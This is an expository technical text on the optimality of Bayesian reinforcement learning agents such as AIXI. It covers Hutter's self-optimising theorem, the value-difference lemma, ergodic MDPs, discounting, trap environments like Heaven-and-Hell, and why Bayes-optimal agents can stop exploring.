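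The same construction makes one of the bad policies in the table Pareto-optimal. Pulling the unknown arm twice was not Pareto-optimal, because switching to the known arm after a reward of 0 did better in "empty" and equally well in "pays". If we add a third environment, in which the first pull gives 0 and the second gives 1 only if the agent pulls the unknown arm again, then pulling the unknown arm twice earns 1 there and switching earns 0. The switching policy therefore no longer does at least as well in every environment.

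The 2002 theorem still holds, so AIXI is Pareto-optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every other agent is too. Pareto optimality is trivial even in classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments because, as they note, μ needs only finitely many states, some of them hidden from the agent. Their construction relies on a choice with permanent consequences, so it does not carry over to a class of ergodic MDPs.

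Balanced Pareto optimality does not become trivial in this way, because the environment μ may have a very small prior weight, in which case π's advantage there adds very little to the weighted sum. For a fixed prior, most policies are not balanced Pareto optimal, but changing the prior can change which policies are.

### Optimal by construction

In his 2003 paper, Hutter also describes a defence of AIXI that needs no further theorem, which is to regard the agent as optimal by construction. If the prior states what the agent believes, the mixture gives the agent's probabilities for everything that might happen. According to decision theory, any agent should maximise expected reward under its own probabilities. Another policy may earn more in the true environment, but the agent could identify it only with information it lacks. On this view, a comparison with an informed agent shows how much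 harder it is to act without knowing μ. The 0.3 that the Bayes-optimal agent gives up in the two-armed example would be due to this ignorance and would not be evidence of a defect in the policy.

Hutter points to two precedents. The first is the Bayesian treatment of bandits, in which the agent starts with a uniform prior over each arm's payout probability and maximises its expected total reward. John Gittins showed how to compute the exact solution from a separate index for each arm. Hutter writes that many regard this solution as optimal, although justified alternatives exist. The second precedent, which Hutter calls more controversial, is Laplace's rule, which starts with a uniform prior over a coin's unknown bias and predicts heads with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s heads in n tosses. AIXI replaces the uniform prior with one based on Occam's razor.

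Gittins's strategy and Laplace's rule both have support that does not depend on accepting the prior. Leike notes that Gittins's strategy achieves the best possible asymptotic bounds on regret, the reward lost relative to always pulling the best arm. Under Laplace's rule, the influence of the uniform prior fades as tosses accumulate. The predicted probability of heads is 0.583 after 6 heads in 10 tosses and 0.5998 after 600 in 1,000, when the observed frequency is 0.6 in both cases. AIXI lacks this kind of support in general, because its actions determine what evidence it receives and the influence of its prior may never fade.

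The argument from construction also applies to every prior. In the two-armed example with a lifetime of 100, suppose the unknown arm in fact pays. An agent that gives this possibility a prior weight of 0.02 tries the arm and earns 100. An agent that gives it 0.01 expects 59.8 from trying the arm and 60 from ignoring it, so it never tries the arm and earns 60. Both agents are optimal by construction, but the second earns 40 less in the same environment.

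A defender can reply that the second agent chose correctly given its beliefs, so any complaint should be about the prior. The reply is fair if the prior reflects real evidence, for example that only one arm in a hundred gives a reward. It is less convincing if the agent is supposed to start with no specific knowledge, because the designer then has to choose the prior and cannot justify that choice by appealing to the agent's beliefs.

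Hutter wanted more than optimality relative to a prior. In the same 2003 paper, he expects AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that it can learn any learnable task and that no other program could learn significantly faster. This claim concerns performance in the true environment, whatever that is, and the argument from construction cannot establish it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related conjecture, that AIXI eventually acts optimally in every computable environment, and reports that it fails for some priors. Leike rejects Bayes optimality and balanced Pareto optimality as criteria because they depend on the prior, and he concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence until someone offers new arguments for its optimality.

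Leike prefers asymptotic optimality, which requires a policy's value to approach the best attainable value in every environment of the class. This criterion does not depend on a prior, but an agent could waste any finite number of initial steps and still satisfy it, whereas Bayes-optimality accounts for every step with positive discount weight. In some classes an agent can meet both standards. Hutter's self-optimising theorem shows that if any policy approaches the best average reward in every environment of the class, the Bayes-optimal policy does too.

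## When the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising

A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, its average reward approaches that of the best policy for that environment. Hutter takes the term from *Stochastic Systems*, a 1986 textbook on adaptive control by Kumar and Varaiya. Control theorists of the time distinguished good long-run performance from finding the right control law. Kumar and Praly (1987) call a controller "self-optimal" if its average squared tracking error is minimal, and they treat "self-tuning" as a separate property. The controller's parameter estimates converge to the true values if the path the system has to follow is varied enough. A self-optimising agent likewise does not have to identify its environment to achieve the same long-run average reward as an agent that knows it.

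Write V_{ν,m}^π for the expected total reward of π in ν over a lifetime of m steps, and V*_{ν,m} for the highest such total. A sequence of policies π_1, π_2, …, one for each lifetime, is self-optimising for M if

(V*_{ν,m} − V_{ν,m}^{π_m}) / m → 0 as m → ∞, for every ν in M

The total loss may grow forever, but it must grow more slowly than the number of steps, m. A policy whose total loss is √m loses 1,000 over a million steps, an average of 0.001 per step. The speed of convergence may differ between environments.

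### Hutter's theorem and the value-difference lemma

Hutter proved in 2002 that if some sequence of policies is self-optimising for M, then the Bayes-optimal policies are self-optimising for M too. The existence of such a sequence is obviously necessary, and it is sufficient without any other assumption about the structure of M. The agent does not need to know the sequence, because the proof uses only its existence.

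The proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy π_ξ with an arbitrary rival. Let L_ν be the rival's loss in ν, meaning V*_ν minus the rival's value. The value-difference lemma bounds the loss of π_ξ in the true environment μ:

V*_μ − V_μ^{π_ξ} ≤ (1/w_μ) · Σ_ν w_ν · L_ν

It takes three steps to prove:

1. The loss of π_ξ is never negative in any environment. Its weighted loss in μ alone is therefore at most the weighted sum of its losses over the whole class.
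2. No policy has a higher prior-weighted value than π_ξ, so the weighted sum of its losses is at most the rival's, which is Σ_ν w_ν · L_ν.
3. Dividing by w_μ gives the bound.

In the earlier example, the agent has a lifetime of 100 and chooses between a known arm that pays 0.6 and an unknown arm, with equal prior weights on the unknown arm paying and being empty. Suppose a rival pulls the known arm ten times, then tries the unknown arm and keeps the better one. It loses 4 if the unknown arm pays and 0.6 if it is empty, an average of 2.3. By the lemma, the Bayes-optimal agent loses at most 2.3/0.5 = 4.6 in either environment. In fact, it tries the unknown arm at once, so it loses nothing if the arm pays and 0.6 if it is empty.

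Suppose the rival is self-optimising, so that L_ν/m tends to zero for every ν. If M is finite, the weighted average of these ratios also tends to zero, and the lemma completes the proof. If M is infinite, the proof needs a further argument, because the rival may learn more slowly in each successive environment. At any given m, there may be infinitely many environments in which it has not yet learned anything.

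Bounded rewards solve this problem. For any ε > 0, there is a finite set of environments whose weights sum to at least 1 − ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average loss per step is at most 1 in any environment, so the remaining environments together add at most ε to the weighted average. Within the finite set, every average loss falls below ε once m is large enough. The weighted average is then at most 2ε, and ε can be as small as we like.

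Suppose, for instance, that the i-th environment has weight 2^(−i) and the rival's average loss in it is the smaller of 10^i/m and 1. At m = 10^6, the rival's average loss is 1 in every environment from the sixth onwards, but the weighted average across all environments is about 0.035. At m = 10^9, the weighted average is about 0.004.

### Ergodic Markov decision processes

To use the theorem, we need to find only one self-optimising policy, which can be crude. For ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, Hutter describes an agent that takes uniformly random actions for the first k_0 steps and estimates the transition probabilities from the results. From then on, it follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact.

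Random actions are enough because every state remains reachable. With S states, the agent can get from any state to any other along a path of at most S − 1 transitions. At each step, a random choice among A actions is the right one with probability at least 1/A, and that action produces the desired transition with probability at least T_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability. The agent therefore completes the path with probability at least (T_min/A)^(S−1). Since this bound is a positive constant, the expected number of observations of each transition grows in proportion to k_0.

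The error in an estimated frequency shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. Hutter states that the resulting loss in average value shrinks at the same rate, as k_0^(−1/2). The random phase lowers average value over the lifetime by at most k_0/m. A longer random phase increases this second loss and reduces the first. The two are equal when k_0 = m^(2/3), where each is m^(−1/3). With a lifetime of a million steps, the agent explores for 10,000 steps, and each loss is about 0.01 per step, up to a constant. *Ergodic MDPs Admit Self-Optimising Policies* (Legg and Hutter, 2004) is a separate technical report on the subject.

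The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore self-optimising for any finite or countable class of ergodic MDPs. For a finite class, its average loss shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/3). An infinite class has no such common rate, because the constant depends on the environment and may have no upper limit.

The class of all ergodic MDPs is uncountable, since transition probabilities can be any real numbers between 0 and 1. Hutter suggests using only rational probabilities, which can approximate the others arbitrarily closely. He also expects most of the results to hold for continuous families under mild conditions, with an integral in place of the sum over environments.

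### How much the bound is worth

Dividing by w_μ makes no difference in the limit, but it can make the bound useless over any realistic lifetime. Suppose that the rival loses exactly m^(2/3) in total in every environment, and that the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01. The bound on the Bayes-optimal agent's average loss is then 100 · m^(−1/3):

| Lifetime m | Rival's average loss | Bound for the Bayes-optimal policy |
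|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10^9 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 10^12 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 1 per step, so every agent satisfies the bound at a million steps. Under AIXI's prior, an environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 2^(−100). The bound then stays above 1 until the lifetime exceeds 2^300 steps, or about 10^90.

The rival's constant can be just as bad. In an MDP with five states, two actions and a T_min of 0.1, the guaranteed probability of completing a path is 0.05^4, or one in 160,000. With ten states, it is about one in 500 billion. These are worst cases, and in many MDPs random actions reach every state much sooner.

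The Bayes-optimal agent may also lose much less than the bound allows. The lemma would be tight only if the agent's entire weighted loss came from μ. In the table's first row, the prior-weighted average loss is at most 0.01 for both the Bayes-optimal agent and its rival. The environments in which the Bayes-optimal agent loses more than 0.1 per step therefore have a combined prior weight of at most 0.1. An agent can rely on this average if its prior reflects how often each environment occurs. If the prior is only a convention, the true environment may be one of those with the larger losses.

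The bound is also tighter when the comparison policy loses less. If some policy lost only √m over m steps in every environment, the Bayes-optimal agent's average loss per step in an environment with weight 0.01 would be at most 0.1 after a million steps.

### The discounted version

The theorem for average reward guarantees only that an agent designed for a long enough lifetime will have a high average reward over that lifetime. It does not guarantee that a single agent improves with age, because the Bayes-optimal policy depends on the lifetime. The policy for a million steps may choose a different first action than the policy for a thousand. Hutter regards this dependence as a weakness and removes it by discounting.

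With discounting, a single policy π_ξ is Bayes-optimal for all time. A policy's loss from step k onwards is the gap between its normalised value and the best value attainable from there. Hutter proved that if there is a policy π̃_k for every k, and the loss of π̃_k from step k onwards tends to zero in every environment as k grows, then the loss of π_ξ in the true environment also tends to zero with probability 1. Leike calls this property strong asymptotic optimality. The policies π̃_k can be unrelated, because each one only has to do well if it takes over at step k.

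The value-difference lemma still holds after any history if posterior weights replace the prior weights. The bound then divides by the posterior weight of μ, which changes as the agent learns. If that weight tended to zero, the bound could grow even while the rival's losses shrank.

Hutter's proof that the weight stays above some positive level uses a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Let z be the ratio of ξ's probability for the percepts so far to μ's, so that the posterior weight of μ is w_μ/z. Write μ(e) and ξ(e) for the probabilities of the next percept given the history and the action. The percept e occurs with probability μ(e) and multiplies z by ξ(e)/μ(e), so the expected next value of z is

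Σ_e μ(e) · z · ξ(e)/μ(e) = z · Σ_e ξ(e) ≤ z

where the sums run over the percepts that can occur in μ. A theorem of Doob's implies that a non-negative supermartingale converges to a finite number with probability 1, so w_μ/z cannot tend to zero.

The earlier two-lever example of Bayes' rule illustrates the calculation. Suppose environment A is true and the agent pulls the first lever. With probability 0.8 the weight of A rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and with probability 0.2 it falls to 1/4. The reciprocal of the weight therefore changes from 2 to either 1.5 or 4, and its expected value after the pull is still 0.8 · 1.5 + 0.2 · 4 = 2.

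Since z starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1/100, so with probability at least 0.99 the weight of the true environment never falls below a hundredth of its prior value. But requiring 99 per cent confidence makes the constant in the bound another hundred times worse.

### Whose history counts

The value of a policy at step k depends on what has happened before, so the premise of the discounted theorem has to specify a history. Leike writes that the theorem "has been a source of great confusion" because the statement in Hutter's 2005 book is not very explicit about the history.

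In Leike's version, a policy π acts in the true environment μ and produces the history. If the policies π̃_k have vanishing losses in every member of M after that history, then π_ξ also has a vanishing loss in μ after it. To apply this result to an agent that follows π_ξ from the start, we have to take π = π_ξ and check the premise on the histories that agent produces.

The rival must do well when it takes over from the Bayes-optimal agent, not only on its own history. Suppose a rival tries the unknown arm at step 1 and pulls the better arm from then on. On its own history, it loses nothing after step 1. But suppose the Bayes-optimal agent has a geometric discount of γ = 0.2 and has pulled the known arm 999 times. Its history contains no result from the unknown arm, so a rival that takes over at step 1,000 would have to test the arm then. If the arm is empty, the rival loses 0.6 at a step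 that carries 80 per cent of the remaining discount weight, a discounted loss of 0.48. The loss would be the same at any other step, so it does not tend to zero and the premise fails for this rival.

The theorem may still apply if an exploring policy π produces the history instead, but its conclusion is then about an agent that switches to π_ξ after π has explored. Leike writes that Bayesian agents might not explore enough by themselves, but they learn enough if another policy explores for them.

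The Bayesian agent's action history is hard to characterise, so Hutter usually has to establish the premise for every possible sequence of past actions. He can do this in ergodic MDPs because the rival policy can ignore the past. It explores from scratch from whatever state it is in at step k, then exploits what it has found.

### Why the horizon has to grow

A new round of exploration that starts at step k and lasts d steps takes up a share 1 − Γ_{k+d}/Γ_k of the remaining discount weight, and this share must tend to zero as k grows. With γ_k = 1/(k(k + 1)), the share is d/(k + d), so a hundred steps of exploration take up half of the remaining weight at step 100 but only about 1 per cent at step 10,000. Later rounds can also be longer. If a round lasts √k steps, its share still tends to zero, while the estimates become arbitrarily accurate.

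Hutter's condition is that γ_{k+1}/γ_k tends to 1, as it does for the discount 1/k². The weights of any fixed number of consecutive steps then become nearly equal, and their share of the total remaining weight tends to zero. Under geometric discounting the ratio is always γ < 1, so exploration of a given length takes up the same share of the remaining weight however old the agent is. Exploring for less time gives up less reward but leaves larger errors in the estimates, so the total loss does not vanish.

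The failure affects the Bayes-optimal agent itself, as well as this method of proof. Suppose the prior weight of "the unknown arm pays" is 0.01. With γ = 0.9, trying the arm has a value of 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.54 ≈ 0.545, compared with 0.6 for the known arm. The agent therefore never tries the unknown arm, and if that arm pays, the agent loses 0.4 at every step. An agent with the same prior and the discount 1/(k(k + 1)) also starts with the known arm. But a single test at step k uses only 1/(k + 1) of the remaining discount weight, a share that shrinks until the agent tries the unknown arm at about step 295. If the arm pays, the agent's loss is zero from then on.

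Leike notes that with a bounded horizon, a sufficiently dogmatic prior can make a Bayesian agent fail in ergodic MDPs in general. A constant γ closer to 1 reduces this problem but does not remove it. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) approximates the average-reward problem by a discounted one with a carefully chosen γ. The gap between the best average reward and the best normalised discounted value is small when γ is close to 1. But for any fixed γ below 1, a small enough prior weight stops the agent from ever trying the unknown arm.

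Hutter (2006) showed that for any sequence of rewards, the average reward up to step m and the discounted value from step k onwards have the same limit as m and k grow, if both limits exist. If the effective horizon grows at least linearly with k, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average does. If the horizon grows at most linearly, the average has a limit whenever the discounted value does. The horizon of a discount such as 1/k² grows linearly, so if either limit exists, both exist and are equal.

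According to Hutter, Bayesian policies for ergodic MDPs before 2002 used either a lifetime fixed in advance or geometric discounting. He describes his policy as the first purely Bayesian one with an unbounded horizon that is self-optimising for these MDPs. As far as he knew, the discounted result was new even for bandits.

### Other classes that qualify

The result for ergodic MDPs directly covers bandits, classification tasks and processes in which each percept is independent of the past. Hutter lists other classes that have self-optimising policies but defers the proofs. These classes include prediction problems, repeated games, certain partially observable MDPs and ergodic processes whose next percept depends on the last several observations and actions.

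In prediction tasks where the agent's predictions do not affect what it observes, a wrong prediction loses reward only at that step. Suppose M is a list of deterministic sequences and the agent receives 1 for each correct prediction. A rival policy can always predict using the first sequence on the list that fits the observations so far. If the true sequence is the i-th, each error eliminates at least one earlier candidate, so this policy makes at most i − 1 errors and its average loss over m steps is at most (i − 1)/m. The argument needs a list, so it does not cover the uncountable class of all deterministic sequences, where every deterministic policy is wrong at every step on at least one sequence.

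**Repeated games.** An opponent whose next move depends only on the last few rounds can act as a small MDP. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat opponent copies the agent's previous move. The agent can restore cooperation at any time by cooperating once, so experimenting does no lasting harm.

**Partially observable processes.** In these processes, the percepts only partly reveal the state. Hsu, Chuang and Arapostathis study a class of them whose transition probabilities depend on an unknown vector of parameters. They assume estimates that converge to the true parameters with probability 1, and use these to construct a policy that is self-optimising under some conditions.

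Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, give a more general criterion that does not refer to states. They call an environment "value-stable" if an agent that has made k arbitrary moves, and then learns what the environment is, can limit its further loss. Compared with an agent that acted optimally from the start, this loss must grow more slowly than k, apart from an arbitrarily small loss per step. The probability of a larger loss must also shrink quickly, at a rate that does not depend on the history. They prove that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimising policy.

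Every finite-state ergodic MDP is value-stable, and so are some environments that cannot be described with finitely many states. In one example, the agent moves along an infinite row of slot machines. It can play the current machine, move one machine up, or return to the start. The best policy can explore the row so slowly that it is never beyond machine √t at step t. After 10,000 arbitrary moves, an informed agent can therefore catch up in about 100 steps. If the agent had to move down one machine at a time instead of jumping to the start, and only the machine at the start paid, it might need 10,000 steps to get back. The best average reward would still be attainable, but the environment would not be value-stable.

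Ryabko and Hutter compare a policy with the best long-run average reward that any single policy can reach, whereas the benchmark in the 2002 theorem is the best policy for each lifetime m. These benchmarks can differ. Suppose an agent can wait for t steps, then collect a reward of 1 at each of the next t steps and nothing afterwards. If it knows its lifetime, it can earn an average of 1/2 by waiting for half of it, but any single policy has a long-run average of 0. To apply the 2002 theorem to a class of value-stable environments, one must also check that the best average over m steps approaches the best long-run average, as it does in finite ergodic MDPs.

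## The Heaven-and-Hell example and its variants

The self-optimising theorem applies only to classes of environments that have a self-optimising policy. In 2000 Hutter described a class of two environments that has none. Self-optimising policies exist for sequence prediction, but the example shows that they do not always exist when actions have lasting effects.

The agent has two actions, left and right. In environment L, going left at step 1 leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step including the first, and going right leads to hell, where the reward is always 0. In environment R, the directions are swapped. Later actions have no effect. Each environment is a deterministic MDP with three states (start, heaven and hell). Neither is ergodic, because the agent can never return to the start or move between heaven and hell.

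Suppose L has a prior weight of 0.6, R has 0.4, and the lifetime is 100. Going left has an expected total reward of 60 and going right has 40, so the Bayes-optimal agent goes left. It earns 100 in L and 0 in R, while an agent that knew which environment it was in would earn 100 in either.

### No policy does well in both environments

Let q be the probability that a policy goes left at step 1, and let m be the lifetime. The policy's expected total reward is q · m in L and (1 − q) · m in R, while the best policy for each environment receives m. The average losses per step are therefore 1 − q in L and q in R, which sum to 1 for every q and m. In a self-optimising sequence of policies, both losses would tend to zero as m grows, so no such sequence exists.

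A deterministic policy incurs the maximum loss in one of the two environments. Tossing a fair coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1/2 per step, the lowest possible. But the agent still spends its whole lifetime in either heaven or hell, and under the prior above its expected total reward is 50 instead of 60.

The value-difference lemma gives an exact bound in this example. The Bayes-optimal agent's weighted loss is 0.4 · 100 = 40, all of it from R. Dividing by the weight of R gives a bound of 100, which is what the agent loses there. For ergodic MDPs, the bound on the average loss shrinks as the lifetime grows, but here it stays at 1. Different weights do not help either. With a weight of 0.999 on L, the agent still goes left and loses everything in R.

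Adding environments to the class cannot solve the problem, because any policy that is self-optimising for the larger class is also self-optimising for L and R. Short programs can compute L and R, so both environments belong to the class of all computable environments. No policy is self-optimising for that class, so the theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI in it.

### One error or a hundred lost rewards

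The cause of this failure is not obvious, because the true environment is in the class and has substantial prior weight, and the agent calculates its expected rewards correctly. The agent even learns as fast as possible, since the reward at step 1 reveals which environment is true. However, an agent in hell learns what it should have done only when it can no longer use the information.

Hutter replies that one cannot blame the Bayes-optimal agent for failing at a task that no policy can solve. He thinks the right theorems to prove are relative ones, which state that if some policy has a desirable property, the Bayes-optimal policy has it too. This is a fair defence of the agent, since no other agent with the same information could do well in both environments, but it is less useful to a designer who wants to know how much reward the agent will earn.

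Hutter also suggests comparing the agent's action at each step with the action an informed agent would take after the same history. Let D_n be the expected number of the first n steps at which the agent's action is worse. Hutter says that the agent can asymptotically learn an environment if D_n/n tends to zero. In R, the Bayes-optimal agent chooses wrongly at step 1, but all later actions are equally good, so D_n stays at 1. After 100 steps the error rate is 0.01, although the agent has lost all 100 rewards. Hutter considers this count fairer in a sense, because the agent had too little information to make the right decision.

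He adds that one might weight each error by its severity, so that a wrong choice between two nearly equal actions matters little. In this example, the refinement can bring back the original problem, because the single error has a weight of 100 if severity is the difference in total future reward. It counts as one error only if the values are normalised to between 0 and 1.

The two ways of counting use different benchmarks. Loss counted from the start compares the agent with one that knew the environment from step 1. Loss counted from the present history compares it with an informed agent that takes over now and has to live with the consequences of earlier actions. For the Bayes-optimal agent in R with a lifetime of 100, the results are:

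| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward lost from step 1, compared with an informed agent | 100 |
| Wrong decisions | 1 |
| Reward lost from step 2, compared with the best still attainable | 0 |

Asymptotic optimality compares a policy's value with the best value still attainable from the present history. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes a strong version, in which the difference must tend to zero, from a weak one, in which it only has to tend to zero on average over time. In Heaven-and-Hell, the best value still attainable from step 2 is 1 in heaven and 0 in hell, and every policy attains it. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal for this class, whatever it does at step 1.

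Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent would count as optimal even if it followed a policy that led it into an inescapable hell. They think this is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, remark that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally".

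### One rewarded action among many

In Hutter's other example, OnlyOne, the worst-case loss is also large, but it is not permanent. The agent has N actions, one of which always gives a reward of 1, while the others always give 0. The class contains N environments, one for each possible rewarded action.

The agent can only try the actions one at a time. A deterministic policy tests at most N − 1 actions in its first N − 1 steps, so in at least one environment all of those steps are errors. Trying the actions in random order reduces the expected number of errors to (N − 1)/2 in every environment. No policy averages fewer errors across the N environments over a lifetime of at least N − 1 steps.

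With 1,000 actions and a lifetime of 100 steps, an unlucky agent earns nothing, just as in hell. But its total loss never exceeds 999, so over a million steps it loses less than 0.001 per step on average. With N actions and a lifetime of m steps, the average loss is at most (N − 1)/m, which tends to zero as m grows, so the class has a self-optimising policy. The Bayes-optimal agent tries the actions in order of decreasing prior weight and keeps the one that gives a reward, so the same bound applies to it.

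In a variant of OnlyOne, the first action fixes the reward for the whole lifetime. The agent has the same candidates and prior information, but it cannot try again. The probabilities that a policy chooses correctly in the N environments sum to 1, so its average losses sum to N − 1. With N = 2, this variant is Heaven-and-Hell. With N = 1,000, every policy loses at least 0.999 per step in at least one environment.

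Hutter uses OnlyOne mainly to show that no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend on the complexity of the environment alone. With 2^20 (about a million) actions, specifying the rewarded one takes about 20 bits, but the agent may make about a million errors. Solomonoff's bound on the summed squared errors in predicting a binary sequence is only about 7 plus a constant when the source takes 20 bits to describe. A wrong guess about a binary digit reveals the correct digit, whereas a wrong action in OnlyOne rules out just one candidate. Complexity is even less informative in Heaven-and-Hell, where both environments are very simple and the agent can still lose its entire lifetime's reward.

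Hutter notes that large bounds can become useful if the agent's early percepts contain a lot of information about the environment. For example, if an observation reveals 17 of the 20 bits, only eight actions remain possible and the agent makes at most seven more errors. Such a hint is useful in OnlyOne whenever it arrives before the agent has found the rewarded action, but in Heaven-and-Hell it has to arrive before the first action.

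### Traps

A trap is a low-reward situation that the agent can never leave, such as hell. Heaven is also permanent, but the agent loses no reward by staying there. The harm from entering hell depends on the difference in reward between the two. If hell gave a reward of 0.9 instead of 0, a policy's average losses in L and R would sum to 0.1. The class would still have no self-optimising policy, but an agent that tossed a fair coin would lose only 0.05 per step in expectation.

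Even an unreliable exit from hell makes the class self-optimising. Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent chance of moving to heaven after each step in hell. A wrong first choice then loses it 100 steps' reward on average, which is only 0.0001 per step over a lifetime of a million steps. But an agent with a shorter horizon may not escape in time. With a lifetime of 100 steps, it still loses about 63 steps' reward on average. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, the wrong choice reduces the agent's normalised value from 1 to about 0.08.

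Loss counted from the start is often called "regret", and researchers ask whether it grows more slowly than the lifetime. In Heaven-and-Hell, no agent can achieve this in both environments, because its regrets in the two sum to m, so one of them is at least m/2. Leike and Lattimore (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, treat regret and asymptotic optimality as separate criteria. They prove that a version of Thompson sampling approaches the best attainable value in expectation in general environments, but they must also assume recoverability to show that its regret grows more slowly than the lifetime.

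*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) classifies the assumptions that researchers use to avoid the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The most common is that the agent can recover from any error, for example because someone periodically returns it to the start. If this happened every 10 steps in Heaven-and-Hell, the agent would lose only 10 units of reward from a wrong first choice, since it would choose correctly in every later round. Other researchers give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of the catastrophic actions or a policy known to be safe, or let it ask a mentor for help.

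Plaut and colleagues classify measuring loss from the present history as an assumption of recoverability, because under this measure an agent that enters hell counts as successful. They consider it unsuitable when some errors are irreparable. Their example is a robotic vehicle that crashes and cannot make up for it by driving superbly afterwards.

### A standing offer

In Heaven-and-Hell, the agent must choose at step 1. In the following variant, constructed here as an illustration, it can postpone the choice indefinitely. At each step the agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 1/2 and changes nothing, or go through a door that leads to either heaven or hell. From that step on, the reward is always 1 in heaven and always 0 in hell. The prior weights are 0.4 for heaven and 0.6 for hell.

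Going through the door has an expected normalised value of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action. If the agent waits before going through, its value is a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.4, which is still below 0.5. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore takes the safe action. The reward of 1/2 has the same probability in both environments, so the posterior weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then faces the same choice at every later step, so it never goes through the door or learns where it leads.

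| Policy | Value if the door leads to heaven | Value if it leads to hell | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go through the door at step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Informed agent, for comparison | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The decision depends on the door being irreversible. If hell lasted only one step and the agent could then return to the safe action, going through would be worth 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.5γ = 0.4 + 0.3γ under geometric discounting. This exceeds 0.5 when γ is above 1/3, and at γ = 0.9 it is 0.67, so the agent would go through at once. With a permanent hell, the agent goes through only if the prior weight of heaven is above 1/2, regardless of its discount. A designer who chooses the prior can therefore keep the agent away from the door by giving hell a weight above 1/2.

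A policy that goes through the door at step 1 has a lower expected value than the Bayes-optimal policy, but it is strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments. From step 2 onwards, the agent is in either heaven or hell and earns the maximum reward possible from there. The Bayes-optimal policy is not asymptotically optimal, because if the door leads to heaven, the agent forgoes 0.5 reward at every step by staying outside.

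Any asymptotically optimal policy must eventually go through the door with probability 1 if it leads to heaven, because the best attainable value is 1 for as long as the offer stands, and an agent that never went through would have a permanent loss. Until the agent goes through, its percepts are the same in both environments, so it also goes through with probability 1 if the door leads to hell. This argument does not depend on the prior, so it holds even if the weight of hell is 0.999. Leike likewise concludes that, in general environments, asymptotic optimality gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps and forces it to explore all of them in case one contains a hidden treasure.

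But the agent can wait a long time before going through the door. With γ = 0.9, less than 1 per cent of the discount weight remains at step 45. At step 1, a plan to go through at step 45 is therefore worth about 0.499, only 0.001 less than the Bayes-optimal policy. But when the agent reaches step 45, going through lowers its expected value from 0.5 to 0.4.

### Why this does not contradict the discounted theorem

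In Hutter's discounted self-optimising theorem, the rival policies must do well when they take over from the Bayes-optimal agent, after its own history. The standing offer is a counterexample only to the stronger claim that the Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in every environment of a class whenever some policy is.

On the Bayes-optimal agent's history, the offer is still open at every step k. Suppose a rival takes over at step k, and let s be the expected share of the remaining discount weight that falls before it goes through the door, with s = 1 if it never does. Its loss from step k onwards is 0.5s if the door leads to heaven and 0.5(1 − s) if it leads to hell. These losses sum to 0.5 for every rival and every k, so they cannot both tend to zero. The theorem's premise therefore fails on the Bayes-optimal agent's own history, and the theorem does not apply there. Because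 the sum is also 0.5 at k = 1, no policy can have a small loss from the first step onwards in both environments.

The policy that goes through the door at step 1 meets the asymptotic criterion only on its own history, in which the choice has already been made. If that policy produces the history and the Bayes-optimal agent takes over at step 2, the premise holds, and the conclusion is correct but trivial because the agent is already in heaven or hell, where all its actions are equally good.

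In the earlier example, a growing horizon eventually led the agent to try the unknown arm, because testing it took up a shrinking share of the remaining discount weight. A growing horizon does not help here, because testing the door puts all of the remaining reward at risk no matter how long the agent waits.

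## Why Bayes-optimal agents stop exploring

In the standing offer, the agent never explored because a wrong step would have been permanent. A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring too early even when it can reverse every mistake at the next step. Economists studied this first and call it incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price, chooses among finitely many prices, and learns from the resulting sales. In general, a seller who maximises expected discounted profit is not certain to learn the demand eventually. Other economists later extended this result to more general sets of prices.

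### An arm that pays 0.9 or 0.3

Suppose a known arm gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. An unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, either 0.9 or 0.3, and 0 otherwise. Each of these two probabilities has a prior weight of 1/2, and the discount is geometric with γ = 0.7.

The unknown arm has an expected reward of 0.6 at the first step, and pulling it also provides information, so the agent starts there. If the first pull fails, the posterior weight of 0.9 becomes

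(0.5 · 0.1) / (0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.7) = 0.125

and the expected reward of the next pull falls to 0.375. The agent might still want to pull again to learn more. The most that it could gain from this is easy to calculate, by supposing that one more pull would reveal the truth with certainty. The agent would then choose the better arm from the following step onwards, and the normalised value of the plan would be

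0.3 · 0.375 + 0.7 · (0.125 · 0.9 + 0.875 · 0.5) = 0.4975

This is less than the 0.5 that the known arm guarantees. A real pull gives only partial information, and its value is only about 0.476. The agent therefore switches to the known arm. From then on it receives no information about the other arm, so its posterior stays at 0.125 and it makes the same choice at every later step.

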